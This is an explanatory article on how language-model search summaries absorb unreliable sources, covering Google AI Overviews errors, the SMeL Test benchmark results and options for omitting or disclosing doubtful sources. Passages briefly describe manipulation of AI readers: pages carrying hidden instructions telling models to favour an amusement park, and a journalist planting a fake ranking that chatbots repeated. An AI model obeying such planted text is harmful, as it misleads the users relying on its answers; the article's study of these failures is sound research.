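# Active filtering in language-model summaries: leaving out unreliable sources and measuring their influence

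## Why a summary can inherit errors from its sources

Active filtering means leaving out of a summary any information that only unreliable sources supply. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, need to do this because those assistants now search the web and write a single answer from the pages they find. Some of those pages are jokes, fiction or advertising. This problem had made headlines a year before *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, introduced the term "active filtering".

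In mid-May 2024 Google switched on AI Overviews for all its users in the United States. A version of Google's Gemini model writes these short texts from web pages, and they appear at the top of the search results. People soon shared screenshots of very odd ones. According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, some users who searched for a way to make cheese stick to pizza were advised to use "non-toxic glue", and in another answer geologists supposedly recommended eating one rock a day. The answers seemed to draw on Reddit comments and The Onion, a satirical site. Google called these "isolated examples" and said such searches are very uncommon.

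Google (2024) then published its own account of what had gone wrong. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no web page treats the question seriously. Google calls a topic with little good material a "data void". One satirical article did address the question, and a maker of geological software had republished it on its website. The overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that covered the subject. The glue advice came from discussion forums. By Google's account, the model repeated both claims from its sources rather than inventing them. Google also reported a small number of overviews in which the model had misread a page, and a very large number of fake screenshots. It made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and user-generated content.

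Two years later, invented pages were still getting through. In ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), a reporter describes looking up a Texas company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals shortly before publishing an investigation into the businessman who had incorporated it. The company's apparent website claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage in six hubs around the world. The company exists on paper, but everything on the site appears to be fiction. The reporters could find no trace of the executives. Other websites listed the Texas phone numbers under a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office, and the domain registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

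Google's AI Overview nonetheless presented the business as real. Even when the reporter searched only for an industry award that the site boasted of, the overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients". Google replied that for uncommon searches "there might not be high quality information published that matches the query", which again describes a data void. Nobody has established who built the site or why, and a lawyer for the businessman's refinery company denied any connection with it. ProPublica also recalls a case of deliberately planted false information, in which a BBC journalist published a made-up article ranking himself first among technology reporters for eating hot dogs. Both Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim.

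### From search results to one text

A web assistant turns a question into one or more searches and collects pages that match. It reduces each page to its text and places the texts, with their web addresses, in the model's context, which is the text a model receives along with a request. The model then writes one answer from all of this, usually with links to some of the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google keeps much of its own version private, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe it as close to RAG. The 7,583 overviews they collected in March and April 2026 cited a median of eight pages and a maximum of 32.

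A bad page can therefore be kept out of a summary if the search doesn't pick it or if the model doesn't use it. Studies disagree about how well the search step does this. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a mean of 0.732 for the pages that overviews cited, against 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same screen. The top ordinary result, however, averaged 0.777, higher than the pages cited in overviews. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search. The two teams used different credibility measures and different queries, which may account for much of the gap. Neither average offers much reassurance about a question like the one about rocks, because Xu and colleagues sampled trending searches, and a data void is most likely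 where hardly anyone is searching.

Once a bad page is in the context, merging makes it harder to spot. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) notes that in a list of results, a manipulative source "is contained to its own slot". The reader sees the name of a satirical site next to its headline and can discount it. In a summary, the same page becomes half a sentence in the same tone as the rest, without the site's name or its other absurd headlines. The summary also hides the fact that the other pages don't make the same claim. If only one of eight recipe pages includes glue, a reader of the merged recipe can't see, as a reader of all eight pages would, that the other seven leave it out.

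In principle, the links solve this problem because anyone can follow them. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam report in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its overviews. Google had made a similar argument there, saying that it warns users of possible errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

Few people check a summary's sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source that the overview cited. People clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. These data are observational, so the overviews may not have caused the whole difference, though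 it remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that visits to outside sites accompany 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. That comparison is rougher because many ChatGPT sessions don't involve looking things up.

Links may do some harm. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI search answers even when the citations were wrong or invented.

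### Relevance, reliability, truth and faithfulness

"The AI got it wrong" can mean several different things, and the Brownsville website is a convenient place to pull them apart.

| Property | What it belongs to | In the Brownsville case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A document, given a question | High: the site was about exactly this company |
| Source reliability | A source, across all its factual claims | Very low: almost everything on it appears to be invented |
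| Truth | One claim | "More than 850 employees" appears to be false |
| Faithfulness | A summary, given its sources | A summary with the 850 employees in it is faithful |

A search engine's first task is to find relevant sources, but a relevant source isn't necessarily a good one. A satirical article about eating rocks is highly relevant to a question about eating rocks. A source's reliability is how often its factual claims can be expected to be true, so a good encyclopedia can still have a date wrong, and an anonymous forum post can be right. Ahdritz and Kleiman add that an outlet can be trustworthy even if it has an ideological slant or covers events selectively, as long as its factual claims are consistently accurate.

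People often mistake faithfulness for truth. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) defines faithfulness formally, using D for the source document, E for knowledge of the outside world and s for a sentence in the summary. The document supports the sentence if D ⊨ s, meaning that s follows from D, and the sentence contradicts the document if D ⊨ ¬s, meaning that the opposite follows. The sentence is a fabrication if D entails neither s nor ¬s, and s does not follow even from D and E together. The definition assumes that D and E do not contradict each other. This is reasonable for studying how models paraphrase news reports, but it excludes every case in which the document itself is false.

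The same gap appears in the tools researchers use to score summaries. Reading thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so they often use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's output. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes instructions for a grader, which should pass a sentence only if the source document supports every factual claim in it, and fail the sentence when in doubt. These instructions are strict, but they don't include checking whether the document is accurate.

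Suppose a model reads the Brownsville website and writes, "Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals has more than 850 employees and six storage hubs." Both figures are on the site, so the grader has to pass the sentence as faithful, even though it is false as far as ProPublica's reporters could tell.

Summaries also often state facts that their cited sources do not support. The AI company Oumi checked a set of AI Overviews and found that roughly nine in ten were accurate, but about half contained facts that the cited pages did not support. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers from the newer Gemini 3 model, up from 37% with Gemini 2. Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes".

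Xu and colleagues split their overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, single statements that can be checked on their own, and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. This figure is closer to the previous, higher one than it seems, because a single unsupported claim is enough to keep a whole answer from being fully supported. About 58% of the overviews in the audit had at least one unsupported claim. The grader agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 test verdicts, but it could not read social media pages. If every claim it marked as unsupported in overviews citing such pages were in fact supported, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

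The more important result for active filtering is that source quality and support for claims were "largely independent" in this audit. Better sources will not stop a model from adding things that no source contains, and a model that copies its sources accurately will also copy any hoax in them.

### What a model has to go on

A model can use its internal knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, to catch a false claim that its sources support. That knowledge should be enough to reject advice to put glue on pizza or eat rocks, but it doesn't help with an obscure Texas company whose website dates from 2026. There the model has to rely on clues in its context, such as a page's address, its style, and whether any other page mentions six oil hubs. ProPublica's reporters had better clues because they called the phone numbers, looked up the domain registration, and found a stray message from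 a website builder in the page's source code. A model that receives only the page's text doesn't have this information.

Internal knowledge also complicates experiments. If a correct fact appears in a summary, it may have come from a document or from the model's training, and a reader can't tell which from the summary alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman avoided this problem by inventing the government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in their documents. These can't have appeared in any model's training data, so any specific detail a model gives about them must come from the context or be a lucky guess.

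Their tests also include two kinds of document that a good summary should not use. A red herring is on topic but unfit for a factual summary, such as fan fiction in which a character mentions an agency's budget. A filler document is an irrelevant page, which they drew at random from a large collection of web text to imitate imperfect search results. A model can discard filler by checking relevance, but to discard a red herring it has to judge reliability, which is much harder.

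### How a bad source shapes the text

A source's influence is the difference between the output with that source and the output when the source is removed or altered. Researchers can estimate it by running the same request both ways. The differences they should look for depend on the form the influence takes.

In the simplest case, the summary repeats a claim from the source, as with the Brownsville award and the glue. If only one document in the context contains the claim, it is easy to trace.

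A source can also change a number or a judgement in a summary in a way that is hard to trace. Suppose three careful estimates of a quantity are all 10, and a worthless page gives 40. A model that averages the four will write 17.5, a figure that appears in none of the documents. Someone who searches the summary for "40" will conclude that the bad page had no effect. Jiang and colleagues describe an imaginary case involving a recommendation, in which a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources carry a severe weather alert and advise people to stay indoors. Two others, outdated or commercially motivated, promote a new outdoor amusement park and include hidden instructions telling language models to favour it. The park may well exist, but advising the user to go there in a storm would be harmful.

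The last form is a change in emphasis or framing, where the bad source affects which points get space and what counts as an open question. Kasianenko and colleagues collected a week of Google results in January 2026 on two conspiracy theories: that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme, and that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a scheme for surveillance and control. The overviews on aircraft trails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory, but 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

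It is hard to know how much of that the sources caused, because the researchers compared different search queries and did not remove documents. Loaded wording in a query, such as "15 minute city segregation", went along with notably different summaries. One overview, in reply to a query about "control", described critics as worried about a blurred line between convenience and surveillance. Critics do complain of that, so a grader checking each claim would probably find no errors.

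## The SMeL Test: summaries written with an unreliable source in view

Benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation usually mark an answer correct if it is true, regardless of which document it came from. A model that takes a correct date from a joke page scores as well as one that takes it from an encyclopedia. Ahdritz and Kleiman designed the Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test) to score a model's choice of sources. The model receives documents of clearly different quality and passes if it doesn't use the bad ones.

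### Invented subjects and seven kinds of source

The main test uses documents that language models wrote about invented US federal agencies, crimes and disasters, in the styles of seven sources. The reliable sources are the Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia, and the unreliable ones are Reddit, the anonymous message board 4chan, fan fiction and text of unknown origin. A line above each document gives its source, such as a fanfiction.net address, so a model doesn't have to recognise the source by its style.

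Ahdritz and Kleiman use these documents in three tasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the model gets a factual question that only a low-quality document answers, and it should reply "I don't know". In "resolving contradictions", a reliable document and an unreliable one give different answers to the same question, and the model should follow the reliable one. The answers in both tasks are random values, such as an agency budget between $1 billion and $200 billion or a disaster death toll between 10 and 1,000.

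In the active filtering task, the model writes a short passage about the agency, crime or disaster instead of answering a question. Its context contains one reliable and one unreliable document about that subject, each with a fact that the other lacks, plus filler documents. A good passage leaves out the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows how often four models failed each task when the unreliable document was fan fiction. Each range covers the failure rates across the three possible reliable documents.

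| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dubious sources | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Resolving contradictions | 24.3–28.3% | 14.0–28.0% | 6.7–16.0% | 2.8–8.0% |
| Active filtering | 29.5–45.7% | 77.3–84.7% | 6.7–24.7% | 48.7–56.2% |

Comparing models within a task is safer than comparing the tasks, because the tasks have different baselines. A model that guessed between two contradictory answers would fail half the time, while one that included every available fact in its summary would fail nearly every time. So a higher failure rate on filtering doesn't prove that filtering is harder, although Ahdritz and Kleiman think it arguably is. But the different baselines can't explain why the models rank differently on the two tasks. OpenAI's o3 was the best of these four models at resolving contradictions, yet it filtered worse than GPT-4o, an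 older OpenAI model.

A likely reason is that a contradiction forces the model to choose. A summary can't give two budgets for one agency, and the quality of the sources is the obvious way to pick one. A grant programme that appears only in fan fiction contradicts nothing in Britannica, so the model can include it without making the summary inconsistent. To leave it out, the model has to apply the warning about sources to a whole passage instead of a single number.

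### The instruction and the grader

In the filtering prompt, Ahdritz and Kleiman ask for a "factual and informative passage" and tell the model that using the context is optional. If it uses the context, it should evaluate the sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy".

The SMeL Test's tables describe the models as having instructions to ignore the unreliable source, but the prompt doesn't say which source that is, so the model has to work it out. The phrase "less trustworthy" is also a comparison, so read strictly it applies to the worse of any two sources, even if that one is fairly good. This makes little difference for 4chan but a lot for Reddit.

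After the model writes its passage, a grader model lists the facts that the passage shares with the unreliable document. The passage fails if the list includes the fact that appears only in the unreliable document. A unique fact is necessary because a summary and the fan fiction could both describe what the agency does, even if the summary didn't draw on the fan fiction. The SMeL hallucination rate is the share of passages that fail.

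"Hallucination" usually means that a model has made something up. Here the model has faithfully repeated a document, so Ahdritz and Kleiman count this as a separate category of hallucination that comes from failing to filter the context.

The SMeL Test uses 600 summaries for each model and pair of sources, but only 150 for Gemini 2.5 Pro because of stricter limits on access. If a share *p* of *n* summaries fails, the 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A failure rate of 30% therefore has a margin of about 3.7 percentage points with 600 summaries and 7.3 with 150.

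### Filtering results

None of the ten models consistently kept the unreliable source out. The next table gives results for eight of them, averaged over the three reliable sources.

| Model | Reddit | 4chan | Fan fiction | Unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 7.4% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| o3-mini | 69.2% | 17.0% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 26.1% | 39.0% | 27.6% |
| o4-mini | 73.3% | 27.7% | 37.9% | 28.0% |
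| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 35.2% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| o3 | 72.5% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.0% | 63.9% | 80.3% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.8% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 58.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its failure rate for individual source pairs ranged from 5% to 25% with 4chan, fan fiction and text of unknown origin, but from 57% to 67% with Reddit. With the first three sources, GPT-4o failed in 20% to 46% of summaries and o3 in 41% to 56%. Claude 3.7, tested without its reasoning mode, failed to keep out fan fiction in 77% to 85% of summaries. It was about twice as good at keeping out text of unknown origin. This is odd, because fan fiction is fictional by definition, while text of unknown origin may well be accurate.

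Models with more parameters (the values set during training) weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, failed less often than Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion, in all six pairs that involved 4chan or text of unknown origin. In Google's Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model was better than the 27-billion one at keeping out 4chan but worse with text of unknown origin.

The failure rate also depended on the reliable document. GPT-4o failed most often when that document was in the style of the New York Times, whichever unreliable source came with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with Wikipedia. Perhaps some reliable documents leave more gaps for a model to fill from elsewhere. Since the rate changes even when the unreliable source stays the same, it can't measure only how much a model trusts fan fiction or 4chan.

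### Do reasoning models filter better?

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also outperform the other models on filtering, though by less than on contradictions. This holds on average across all twelve source pairs, where the four reasoning models in the table (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) had a mean failure rate of 39%, against 56% for the other four.

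Results for individual models are much less consistent. On filtering, o3 scored worse than GPT-4o in 11 of the 12 pairs, and in ten of those the gap was too large for sampling error to explain. It also scored worse than the small Llama 3.1 8B in ten pairs. o4-mini scored better than GPT-4o in six pairs and worse in the other six. The advantage for reasoning models therefore comes mostly from the strong results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and from the poor results of the non-reasoning models Claude 3.7 and Gemma 3 27B.

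These models differ in size, maker and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, came closer by comparing thinking and non-thinking versions of two Qwen models. In one of their tasks, a model has to summarise three named documents. It can't read them, but it can call a second model, which returns a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers replaced one headline claim in each of these summaries with a false one. For example, in the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, they wrote that it used convolution instead of attention.

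The thinking versions passed on fewer of the false claims. The share fell from 38.6% to 35.5% for the larger Qwen model and from 42.2% to 32.5% for the smaller one. In a setup closer to SMeL, where the researchers added a false claim and left the true ones in place, thinking lowered the share from 23.8% to 16.3% for the larger model and from 24.8% to 14.4% for the smaller. However, on items that the models got right unaided, thinking made them slightly more likely to pass on a false claim that had replaced a true one. The task does not mark the second model as unreliable and provides no better source, so the result bears on filtering only indirectly. It is consistent with reasoning helping modestly, an effect that o3's particular weaknesses could easily outweigh.

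General improvements in models may not carry over to this skill either. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models got better at telling true claims from false ones but not at accounting for a source's reliability.

### The Climate Resilience Grant Program

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often correctly identifies a source as unreliable early on, then stops following its own warning as the text gets longer. In their main example, the model summarizes an invented agency with a Wikipedia document and a piece of fan fiction in its context. Only the fan fiction mentions a "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

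The model's plan correctly classes the fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source. But it then adds the note "Use with caution" and suggests that the story might illustrate activities such as grant programmes if another document corroborates them, with priority given to the Wikipedia description. The plan is already weaker than the instruction, which was to discard the less trustworthy source.

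No other document corroborates the grants. The model still drafts a sentence saying the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants" for local projects like better irrigation and flood protection. In the final summary, this becomes "a Climate Resilience Grant Program".

The word "may" is all that remains of the warning. A reader would probably take it to mean that the agency's activities vary or that the records are incomplete. Nothing in the summary indicates that the programme comes from a made-up story.

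Ahdritz and Kleiman also count the vaguer draft as a hallucination, since only the fan fiction mentions such grants. That is harder to establish from the sentence alone, because real agencies often give grants and a model could have written the same thing with no fan fiction in its context. There is little doubt that a draft containing the programme's name took it from the fan fiction.

The SMeL Test found a similar gap between a model's judgement of its sources and its answer when it tested contradictions in real news. In one article, Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt, and in another he wore a pink one. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know", although it had been told to discard less trustworthy sources. When asked to explain, it replied that the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, so it could have given the colour in the Reuters document.

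Models can easily tell which of the test's sources are trustworthy when they judge them one at a time, so Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that the main difficulty is ignoring text already in the context. The same weakness makes models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page. If they are right, training models to resist such attacks, or to follow instructions over long contexts, might also improve filtering.

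A few traces can't show how common the problem is, but Yang and colleagues counted something similar in two other tasks, where they corrupted the results of web searches and small computer programs. Among the web search runs in which the two thinking Qwen models gave the false answer, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% for the smaller model and 59% for the larger. In arithmetic, the figures were 88% and 96%, and in most of those runs the reasoning also contained the correct value. Across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false content in these two tasks warned the user. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also reports models that question a source and then endorse it.

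### What the score misses

The SMeL hallucination rate counts only what a summary should have left out, not the reliable facts it should have included. An empty summary would therefore pass, as would a few vague sentences about an agency that serves the public. A model that writes long, detailed passages has more chances to fail, which may partly explain o3's poor score. A fairer measure would count filtering as successful only when a summary includes the reliable document's unique fact and omits the unreliable one, because a summary that omits both may only be short.

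The score is also likely to penalise some honest writing. For example, a summary might say, "A fan-fiction story gives the agency a Climate Resilience Grant Program, but no factual source mentions one." A grader that lists facts shared by the summary and the story would probably include the programme. The sentence does break the instruction to discard the source, but no reader would take it to mean that the programme exists, and there is a case for telling people about a doubtful source instead of silently dropping it.

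A list of shared facts can miss other kinds of influence. A lurid 4chan post about a crime might lead a model to give more space to the violence, or to call the police investigation controversial, even if the summary takes no facts from the post. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) documents a related distortion: models writing reports from sources often oversimplify and reach conclusions that the cited evidence doesn't really support. To find out whether the post changed the emphasis, one would have to compare the summary with another written without the post.

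The grader can also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models on deciding whether a cited page supports a claim. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of supported claims a grader finds with the share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1. The cases were deliberately hard, and less than a fifth of the claims had support. Graders do better when they only have to look for one known statement. In the summarisation task of Yang and colleagues, the grader agreed with human judgements in 94.4% of 126 cases. The SMeL grader's task is probably between these two in difficulty, because it has to draw up its own list of shared facts.

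Such errors affect low failure rates most. If *t* is the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the grader misses, and *f* the share of good summaries that it wrongly fails, the measured rate is *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*. When *m* and *f* are both 5%, a model that fails 60% of the time will score 59%, but a model that fails 5% of the time will score 9.5%, nearly double its true rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best results are in this range, and the confidence intervals don't account for these errors because they cover only sampling error.

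### Should a summary always leave out Reddit?

Every model in the table had its highest failure rate on Reddit. These failures are also the least meaningful, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. A post there might be a joke about putting glue on pizza or a careful account by someone who lives on a flooded street.

The contradiction results suggest that the models rank Reddit below the reliable sources. When Reddit contradicted Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia, GPT-4o failed to give the reliable answer in only 26% to 34% of cases. Nothing contradicted the Reddit document in the summary task, and its fact appeared in 60% to 79% of summaries. The models seem to use Reddit unless a more reliable source contradicts it. Many people research this way, although a careful writer would say where the fact came from.

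Whether the policy is wrong depends on the claim. A budget figure that only a Reddit user gives should probably stay out of a factual summary, since an official figure ought to exist. But a Reddit post could be the best source available on what it was like to be in the storm. The SMeL Test requires both to be left out, because under its instruction Reddit is "less trustworthy" than Britannica.

Excluding Reddit lowers the models' average failure rates without changing which model does best. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate falls from 23% to 10%, GPT-4o's from 41% to 31% and o3's from 54% to 48%. These lower figures better measure how often the models used sources that clearly didn't belong in a factual summary.

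The models' results roughly match Ahdritz and Kleiman's own prior judgements of source quality, so the two researchers suggest that the contradiction task could automatically measure how much a model trusts one source compared with another.

### Invented documents and real news

The invented subjects keep a model's internal knowledge from affecting the results, but Ahdritz and Kleiman acknowledge that inventing them also causes problems. Language models can't perfectly imitate the writing on 4chan or in the New York Times, so a model that judges sources by fine details of style might do worse here than on real pages. Some models also occasionally suspected that the information was fictional.

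This suspicion could matter because a model that treats an agency as invented has less reason to prefer the Britannica article about it to the fan fiction, since both would be fictional. Ahdritz and Kleiman reply that a model should still follow the instruction and discard untrustworthy addresses. They add that models might react the same way to real events that happened after their training ended, because those would be equally unfamiliar. The second point is a good one, since news is among the most common reasons people need a web search.

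To see whether the results held for real text, The SMeL Test used pairs of news articles, one from Reuters and one labeled as coming from an unknown source. Each pair had an inserted contradiction about a trivial detail. For example, a person might wear a red shirt in one article and a green one in the other. The models then had to answer a question about that detail.

The models did worse than on the invented documents. Llama 3.3 70B's failure rate rose from an average of 32.3% on the invented documents to 43.1%, GPT-4o's from 20.3% to 28.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.3% to 24.0%. However, Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, and the contradiction task counts anything other than the correct answer as a hallucination. If the same rule applied here, most of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers rather than false ones.

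Judging by the news test, artificial writing doesn't seem to have made the models look worse than they are at resolving contradictions. The test doesn't show whether the same is true of active filtering, because the models answered questions instead of writing summaries. It was also still partly artificial, since the details were invented and one of them, a shirt colour, would be unusual in a news article.

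Document order can also affect the results. In the contradiction task, Llama 3.3 70B tended to favour whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. When Wikipedia contradicted Reddit, GPT-4o was 15 to 29 percentage points less accurate if Wikipedia came first. Ahdritz and Kleiman shuffled the documents at random, so their order doesn't favour either kind of source overall, and errors remained in both orders.

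The tasks are also much simpler than ordinary web search. A model writes a short passage and has at most two relevant documents, far fewer than a typical AI Overview cites. The test doesn't cover outdated information either. A ten-year-old encyclopedia article can be reputable but wrong, and Ahdritz and Kleiman expect filtering out such material to be even harder.

### Newer models

The SMeL scores are for models from early 2025. The versions of Claude, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini in the tables all date from February to April of that year. Yang and colleagues tested more recent models. Their experiments differ from the SMeL Test in several ways but give some idea of what has changed since.

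In the summarisation task with replaced claims, the 14 models still passed on the false claim 40.1% of the time on average. Gemma 4 31B did best, at 22.5%, and the smaller Gemma 4 12B did worst, at 61.4%. Models passed on more false claims about papers published after their training than about older ones, as one would expect if they relied partly on internal knowledge to catch the errors. When tested on some of the web search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted plausible false answers about half the time.

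Better instructions helped a little. In tests with six of the models, a prompt to compare the second model's output with the summarising model's own knowledge lowered the average share of false claims from 39.0% to 29.3%. Accuracy with correct information also fell, from 68.1% to 63.7%, which suggests that such a prompt can make a model more likely to reject good sources as well. A prompt to verify conflicting information with further calls lowered the share of false claims only to 35.2%, but without the loss of accuracy.

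Labels had even less effect. The researchers marked false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told the models to take the label into account. Average adoption was 72.4% with the Wikipedia label and 72.0% with the Reddit label. Labels that rated reliability as "High" or "Low" made a slightly larger difference, 74.9% against 70.3%.

In the SMeL Test, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to filter out Reddit about eight times as often as 4chan. The difference likely has two causes. SMeL documents differ in style and content as well as address, whereas Yang and colleagues put different labels on the same kind of text. The SMeL models also always have a reliable document to write from, while in the search experiment the false value had replaced the true one. The SMeL results don't show how much of the filtering depends on the address and how much on the writing. A simple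 test would be to swap the addresses on otherwise identical documents.

### Training without source labels

Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the problem to pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The documents come in no particular order and usually without a record of their source. If a model learns to tell a newspaper from a forum at all, it must do so mainly from superficial features of style. It also rarely sees several documents on one subject together, so it gets little practice at spotting where they disagree.

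*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple mathematical version of this idea. Imagine that the training text comes from only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without source labels has to guess which one it is reading, and its prediction for the next word is an average over the two possibilities:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

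Suppose a phrase has a probability of 0.20 in Reddit text and 0.01 in Wikipedia text. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the text being from Reddit, the phrase gets a probability of 0.029. A few chatty sentences might raise that 10% to 60%, which raises the phrase's probability to 0.124. Whoever writes the text can thus push the model into what the paper calls "Reddit mode". A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't have to infer it, so the second factor in the formula disappears.

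This explains well why models might be bad at recognising sources. It may not explain the failures in the SMeL Test, where the model can read the address of every document, and where Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the fan fiction before using it. Ahdritz and Kleiman's other explanation, that models struggle to ignore what is in their context, fits that case better. The two explanations could be connected, because a model that had learned from the start to distinguish fan fiction from encyclopedias might more easily act on the distinction later. The trace can't show whether this is true.

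Correcting the habit after pretraining has proved difficult. Yang and colleagues used several standard methods to train three models to resist false search results. The most consistent method gave each model pairs of responses and rewarded it for preferring the one that resisted. All three models then adopted false results less often, but the largest drop was only 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that drop also became less accurate when the search results were correct.

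Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore suggest conditional pretraining, in which each training document comes with information such as its web address. When they wrote, researchers had tried this only in small models without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Steerable by Design* goes further by feeding this information in through a separate channel. The model can read from the channel while generating text but can't write to it, so the text can only indirectly influence how the model uses the channel.

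*MAPLE* (2026) provides some evidence that keeping the labels is worthwhile. In its experiments on news text, models that had geographic metadata during pretraining did modestly but consistently better than models that received it only when answering. Web addresses seemed to carry most of the useful information, probably because they identify the country and the outlet. But the questions in these experiments, such as "Who is the president?", have different valid answers in different places, and metadata helps the model pick the one that fits the place. To filter out fan fiction, a model would have to learn from an address that a source's claims don't belong in a factual summary, and the geographic results offer no direct evidence that it would.

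## Omitting, labelling or weighing a doubtful source

A model that recognised every piece of fan fiction would still need a rule for what to do with it. Researchers have defended three rules. The model can omit claims found only in an untrustworthy source, include them and disclose the source's interests and track record, or weigh them, so that the source's reliability changes the model's confidence but excludes nothing in advance.

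### Omit

Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that an assistant providing factual information should "categorically ignore" sources that are fictional or completely unattributed. They say it need only prefer more trustworthy sources to forums, blogs and social media, but their filtering task is stricter and also penalises the use of Reddit.

When a summary includes a doubtful claim with a warning, readers can misread the claim or repeat it without the warning. Leaving the claim out avoids both problems. But readers then can't tell what is missing or why, so they can't notice when a model has left out a good source.

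Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, objects to systems that use a trained classifier to sort documents into "factual" and "unfactual" and then delete the unfactual ones, because this treats the classifier's training data as the single source of truth. Historians and journalists instead consult several sources, present evidence about how reliable each one is, and explain why they disagree.

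### Disclose

Fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network must already disclose a source's relevant interests if a reader might reasonably think those interests could affect the source's accuracy. Schlichtkrull wants language models to do the same. In preliminary experiments, one popular chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A link to the page wouldn't have helped a reader who didn't know who ran the site.

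A media background check is a short text that supplies this context, such as who owns an outlet, how it makes money, what biases it has and which fact-checks it has failed. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written examples from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, and tested whether language models could write similar ones.

The language model first lists information about the outlet from its training data. The system then runs seven fixed Google searches, each on a different aspect of the outlet, and takes the top 30 results from each. A smaller model searches these pages for answers to set questions, for example about funding. Finally, the language model adds the answers to its list, with instructions not to delete anything.

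To score the result, Schlichtkrull broke each human-written check into atomic claims and counted how many the generated check also supported. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of them from memory and 26.1% with search, and contradicted about 6% in both cases. The measure is noisy, since human-written checks scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but the models still missed most of what the volunteers had found.

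Some of the errors concern information that readers need. Natural News, a conspiracy and pseudoscience website, makes its money from online advertising according to the volunteers' check, but mainly from selling health supplements and other products on its site according to the generated check. These two sources of income would give the site different motives for publishing a false story about vaccines.

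Even so, imperfect checks helped in two small tests with 11 researchers in language technology. In one, the researchers answered questions using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with background checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The checks made no statistically significant difference to how hard the researchers found the questions.

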